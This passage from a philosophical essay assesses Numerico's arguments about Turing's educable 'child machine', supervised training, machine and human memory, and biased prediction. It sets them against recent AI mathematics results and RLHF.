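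Numerico could reply that the persona prompt is a form of interference, and that the models needed people to tell them how to behave. Jones and Bergen say that every AI system needs some kind of instruction. However, the prompt is more like a part written for an actor than an education. The model received the whole prompt before the conversation began and did not have to work anything out by trial and error with a teacher.

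The experiment better supports a more general claim, that people's standards for machines are social and change over time. Weizenbaum argued that inventing tools also changes how people see themselves. Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen suggest that because computers have become so good at logic and numbers, people may now see social intelligence as the human quality that is hardest to imitate. ELIZA's occasional wins are consistent with this, since some interrogators picked it because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI.

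### Whether a child machine could reflect

González Fernández argues that the child machine could never become a thinking adult, because an adult mind needs introspection and critical reflection and an algorithm has neither. He directs this argument mainly at classical AI.

González Fernández starts with Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 99 and 15, dividing 99 by 15 leaves 9, dividing 15 by 9 leaves 6, and dividing 9 by 6 leaves 3. Since 3 divides 6 exactly, the answer is 3. Someone can follow these steps correctly without understanding what they are for. If the instructions are instead to find two odd numbers whose sum is odd, a machine that keeps trying pairs will never stop. A person can see that the task is impossible, and González Fernández thinks that this takes introspection.

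The example is weaker than it looks. Any two odd numbers have the form 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1), which is even. A computer can derive this by following the rules of algebra, and a program could look for such a proof before starting to search. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but nobody has shown that people can do this either.

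Numerico could agree that blindly following fixed rules is not enough, but reply that her child machine has a teacher. The teacher can interrupt a pupil that keeps repeating the same steps and ask what it is trying to do. González Fernández compares critical reflection to Socratic questioning, which takes place between people. A pupil might learn the habit of questioning its own rules from a teacher who keeps questioning it.

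He would probably answer that a pupil running on a computer is still only following rules while it talks to its teacher. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. The people outside are convinced that the man understands them, but he knows from introspection that he does not.

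If that is right, conversation cannot establish understanding, and neither a teacher nor an interrogator could ever tell whether the child machine had come to understand. But people also have to judge one another's understanding from the outside, so the argument applies to them too. González Fernández grants that Searle's experiment may only raise a reasonable doubt.

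## How Numerico measures later AI against Turing

Numerico also uses Turing's idea of education to judge the machine learning of recent decades. She starts from a warning in his 1951 talk about what should count as teaching a machine.

### Training sets and Turing's warning

Turing thought that well-chosen experiences could speed up a machine's education. But he called it "a gross form of cheating" to choose them so that the machine automatically grew into "a previously intended form". The intelligence would then presumably belong to whoever had planned the result, as if a man were hiding inside the machine. In her 2023 chapter in Agrusti's volume, Numerico asks whether people who train machines on labelled examples are cheating in this way.

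Mauro Mezzini explains how such training works in another chapter of the same volume. The trainer has examples and knows the right class for each. The network assigns each example a class, and a program compares this with the right answer and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The program repeats this hundreds of times, until the error reaches a chosen level or stops falling.

People supply those right answers before training begins, and even in unsupervised learning they decide beforehand what the algorithm will treat as similar. A program that compares animals by colour will group a polar bear with a swan, while one that compares them by number of legs will group it with a lizard.

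Numerico leaves open whether this amounts to what Turing called cheating. That depends on what he meant by a "form", and he was talking about the structure of the machine. Someone who labels photographs decides which answers are right, but not how the network will tell a cat from a dog. Mezzini notes that even the programmer may know nothing about how the network does it. A machine that only stored the labelled answers would be closer to Turing's hidden man, and testing on new examples can rule that out.

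AlexNet passed a test of this kind in 2012, when it won an image-classification contest by a wide margin. Numerico's 2024 genealogy of AI describes AlexNet as unsupervised, but it learned from the labelled photographs of the ImageNet database. Its trainers supplied the categories, but it learned to apply them to pictures that nobody had labelled for it, so this isn't gross cheating. However, a network trained this way cannot discover that its categories are bad.

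The chapter barely discusses language models, since most of it probably predates ChatGPT. Turing's warning applies more to some parts of their training than to others. They learn mostly from texts that people wrote for other purposes, so nobody arranged those experiences to produce a planned result. Companies then train the models further to behave as helpful assistants, which is a result planned in advance.

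Wiener's account of learning would count a network that adjusts to its labels as learning, whoever planned the labels. He treated learning as a complex kind of feedback. A gunner who has fired too far to the left uses simple feedback when he aims the next shot further right, and the complex kind when he changes his whole method of aiming.

Numerico observes that this kind of learning can be guided entirely from outside, and objects that originality also matters in learning. In the chapter's abstract, she says that AI needs a definition of learning loose enough to cover any change in behaviour based on set parameters, so that what happens inside a machine can stand in for human learning from experience. Turing's warning is useful to her because it sets a stricter standard than Wiener's.

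### Surprise and clear goals

That stricter standard creates a dilemma. When a machine surprises us, we are convinced that it has learned, but we also want to control what it learns. Numerico thinks surprise and control are compatible in games such as chess and Go, where everyone knows what winning is. The designer can reward moves that lead to a win, and a strange move is good if it wins. She asks how one would measure success outside games, for example in a program that recommends the best candidate for a job. Any measure involves choices about what matters, and its designers seldom state those choices openly.

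Mezzini's research illustrates the problem better than her examples do. He and his colleagues trained networks on student records to predict which education students at Roma Tre would drop out. The table shows how one of these networks performed on students outside its training data.

| | At enrolment | With data up to the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the test group | 442 | 263 |
| Correct predictions | 61.5% | 90.1% |
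| Students who dropped out | 213 | 36 |
| Dropouts the network identified | 159 (74.6%) | 14 (38.9%) |

The network made a much larger share of correct predictions with the later data. But 227 of the 263 students in the later group graduated, so predicting that everybody would graduate would have been right 86.3 per cent of the time. Even though graduation is a plain fact, whether the network did better depends on what the prediction is for. A university that wants to find students who need help may care more about the last row, where the result got worse.

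Numerico's examples of bad surprises are a Google image-recognition program that confused a Black woman with a gorilla, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016. Microsoft withdrew Tay after a few hours because it had picked up racist views from people online. Tay is an awkward case for her because it learned through language and from contact with a community, much as she thinks a machine should. But it had no teacher, so it supports her emphasis on skilled teaching and counts against any suggestion that social interaction is enough.

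In *Nell'artificio dell'intelligenza*, a January 2023 newspaper review of books by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the entrepreneur Erik Larson, Numerico returns to the contrast between games and the real world. A self-driving car has to cope with floods and with road markings hidden under snow, and nobody can label every such case in advance. Numerico reports a suggestion by Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, that pedestrians should learn to behave predictably around these cars. This would reverse Turing's plan by educating people so that the machine can manage without education.

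### Stored data and human memory

Numerico's other main criticism concerns memory. In *A genealogy of the ambiguous use of digital memory in machine learning* (2021), she argues that people came to confuse an electronic store with a human ability because they used the word "memory" for both. She traces the confusion to cybernetics. A machine or animal needs some record of its past results to adjust to them, and Wiener described that record in the same terms for both. His model came from his work during the Second World War on devices for predicting the path of enemy aircraft.

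In the 2024 talk, Numerico says that data in a digital store stay identical and that anyone who knows where they are can retrieve them at will. People instead reconstruct a memory each time they recall it, through associations that depend on imagination and emotion and are often unpredictable, as anyone who has been in mourning knows.

This describes a database well, but a trained network less well. A language model does not normally look up its training texts. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, and the model uses them to produce each answer afresh, which is partly why it can misquote a book or invent one. The 2024 genealogy mentions both that models make unpredictable errors and that they sometimes repeat training texts directly. A language model therefore fits neither side of Numerico's contrast between a perfect archive and human memory.

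Independently of that contrast, Numerico argues that predicting the future from past data assumes a stable world. Because the past is full of injustice, she says, that injustice then weighs twice on the same people. Suppose a company used to hire 40 of every 100 men who applied and 20 of every 100 equally qualified women (the numbers are invented). A system trained to predict hiring from these records will rank the men higher. If the company follows the ranking, its next records will contain even fewer women.

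Sometimes the machine even exaggerates the pattern. The 2024 genealogy cites research in which Sasha Luccioni's group at the AI company Hugging Face asked image generators for pictures of people in various professions. According to Numerico, the pictures of judges, doctors and managers showed a smaller share of women and ethnic minorities than the real professions have.

Numerico is less convincing when she guesses at motives. In the 2021 article, she discusses a model that predicts how likely cancer patients are to die after starting chemotherapy. She suspects that hospitals or insurers might use it to avoid treating poor or Black patients, and says the study seems to legitimise such discrimination. They could use it that way, but a doctor could also use the same prediction to spare a dying patient a painful treatment. The passage she quotes from the study reports accurate estimates across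 races and sexes and does not recommend cutting care.

She examines the logic of prediction in "Towards a critique of algorithmic reason", an essay in *Potenza, meccanicismo e limiti del digitale* (2021), edited by Ada Tenuti. Systems that look for patterns in data about people rely on the assumptions that the past will recur and that people who are similar in some respects will behave similarly in others. Numerico adds that their predictions can never be false. For example, if a system gives a job applicant a 90 per cent chance of failing and the applicant succeeds, the prediction isn't false, because it included a 10 per cent chance of success.

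This is true of one applicant but not of a thousand. If half of a thousand people with that rating did well in the job, the system would clearly be wrong. But a company that rejects all thousand will never find out. Numerico's objection is therefore strongest where acting on a prediction prevents people from collecting evidence against it.

### Two portraits of Turing

In the 2010 article, Turing breaks with pure computation and doubts that a computer can work as the brain does. By contrast, the abstract of the 2021 article on memory lists him, with Wiener and the neural-network pioneers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, among scientists who thought a digital device with enough space could reproduce the activity of human memory "perfectly well".

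The article offers no evidence for this claim about Turing. Numerico bases her argument on Wiener and J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wrote about cooperation between people and computers. The only work by Turing in her references is the 1936 paper, which she cites for the limits of computation. The obvious text to use would be Turing's 1950 estimate of how much storage a computer would need, but that estimate was for playing the imitation game, and he expected the computer to need suitable programming as well.

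The 2024 talk partly reconciles the portraits. In it, the machine's large memory matters because it holds instructions as well as data, which lets some instructions rewrite others as the machine learns.

When a P-type machine runs on a computer, the computer stores the machine's incomplete table as data, and a fixed program fills in or erases entries according to the trainer's signals. Training changes the table but not the program. Turing therefore did not have to choose between the computer and the trained machine, because storage and education were parts of one plan.

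But this solution is a problem for the 2010 article, because if education can consist of instructions that rewrite other instructions, Turing's interest in education does not show that he rejected a computational model of intelligence. The talk does not support the 2021 abstract either, since a machine that has to reorganise its own instructions needs more than space. Numerico does not discuss the change. In the talk she moves straight on to the differences between digital and human memory, so Turing now appears as an early believer in the project she is criticising.

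### Errors and trust

In her essay on algorithmic reason, Numerico writes that Turing introduced the idea of machine intelligence, which led to a field whose researchers expected to reproduce intelligence with algorithms. She also cites his remark that an intelligent machine must be able to make mistakes, and uses it to ask how anyone could detect the mistakes of a system whose workings nobody can check. She wants people to be able to inspect the data and goals behind automated decisions, and wants someone to answer for the results.

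This is a reasonable extension of Turing's point. A teacher can safely let a pupil make mistakes because the teacher will notice and correct them. When a bank's program wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant suffers the consequences, and the program may never be corrected.

The 2024 genealogy contains a weaker argument. Numerico asks how we can trust the decisions of a machine designed to deceive people, like the one in Turing's game. But a program that scores loan applications is not designed to pretend to be anyone. The question makes more sense for a chatbot, whose fluent style may lead people to trust false answers.

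### The evidence from AI mathematics

Recent AI mathematics can test several of these claims, although Numerico does not make the comparison. A proof can be completely unexpected and still have a clear standard of success, because a program such as Lean can check every step.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems that included this one.

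In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. This 1991 conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. According to Yang Liang's October 2026 report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, the key to the new proof was an auxiliary equation that the AI constructed. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. Its system also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had relied on as an assumption about how hard it is to tell whether a logical formula can be made true.

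Turing's charge of cheating does not fit these results. Trainers cannot arrange a machine's experiences to produce a proof that nobody knows, and a man inside the machine could not have supplied it either. The results also undermine the 2021 memory article's remark that algorithms only let machines do what programmers prescribe, since OpenAI's programmers prescribed a way of learning without prescribing the equation.

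In her 2023 review, Numerico repeats, apparently with approval, Larson's argument that nobody knows how to program abduction, the kind of inference a detective makes when guessing an explanation from a few clues. Proposing a new equation before knowing whether it will help is a similar kind of guess, so the proof is evidence against Larson's argument, at least within mathematics.

The model's solution of Erdős's problem is also evidence against Numerico's view that a machine can get initiative only by interacting with a teacher. People had trained the model, but nobody had to teach it that problem.

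The evidence supports Numerico on clear goals. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines results that OpenAI published on 6 October. The company had given its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372, of which it counted 63 per cent as fully solved. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42 per cent of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. People can find such errors in mathematics and agree that they are errors, which is much harder with a list of recommended job applicants.

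The certificates also show a limit to Numerico's worry about opaque systems. Nobody can follow everything that happens inside the network, but people can still confirm a theorem if they can check its proof separately. Her worry remains serious where no separate check exists.

A correct proof can still communicate poorly. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that one AI-written paper explains routine matters at length but introduces its main idea deep in the text, without emphasis. Yuen also writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". This fits Numerico's distinction between using language to represent knowledge and using it to communicate, since the AI did the first much better than the second.

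People also still decided which problems were worth solving. In a conversation in March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, discussed how AI helps most when people can verify its answers. According to OpenAI's summary, they noted that research at the frontier still depended on human judgement, creativity and careful goal-setting. Results since then have weakened the point about creativity, but people still gave the model its goals, the 4,000 problems.

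Language models do have human teachers of a sort, though the teaching resembles the training of a P-type machine more than the conversation Numerico has in mind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. These judgements work much like pleasure or pain signals.

The 2024 genealogy mentions the people who rate answers as part of a large workforce whose labour AI companies exploit. Numerico does not ask whether they are also the teachers her 2023 chapter called for. They supply human judgement that the training texts lack, but she wanted experts in teaching who would respond to a pupil's progress, and someone who rates one answer after another has little chance to do that.
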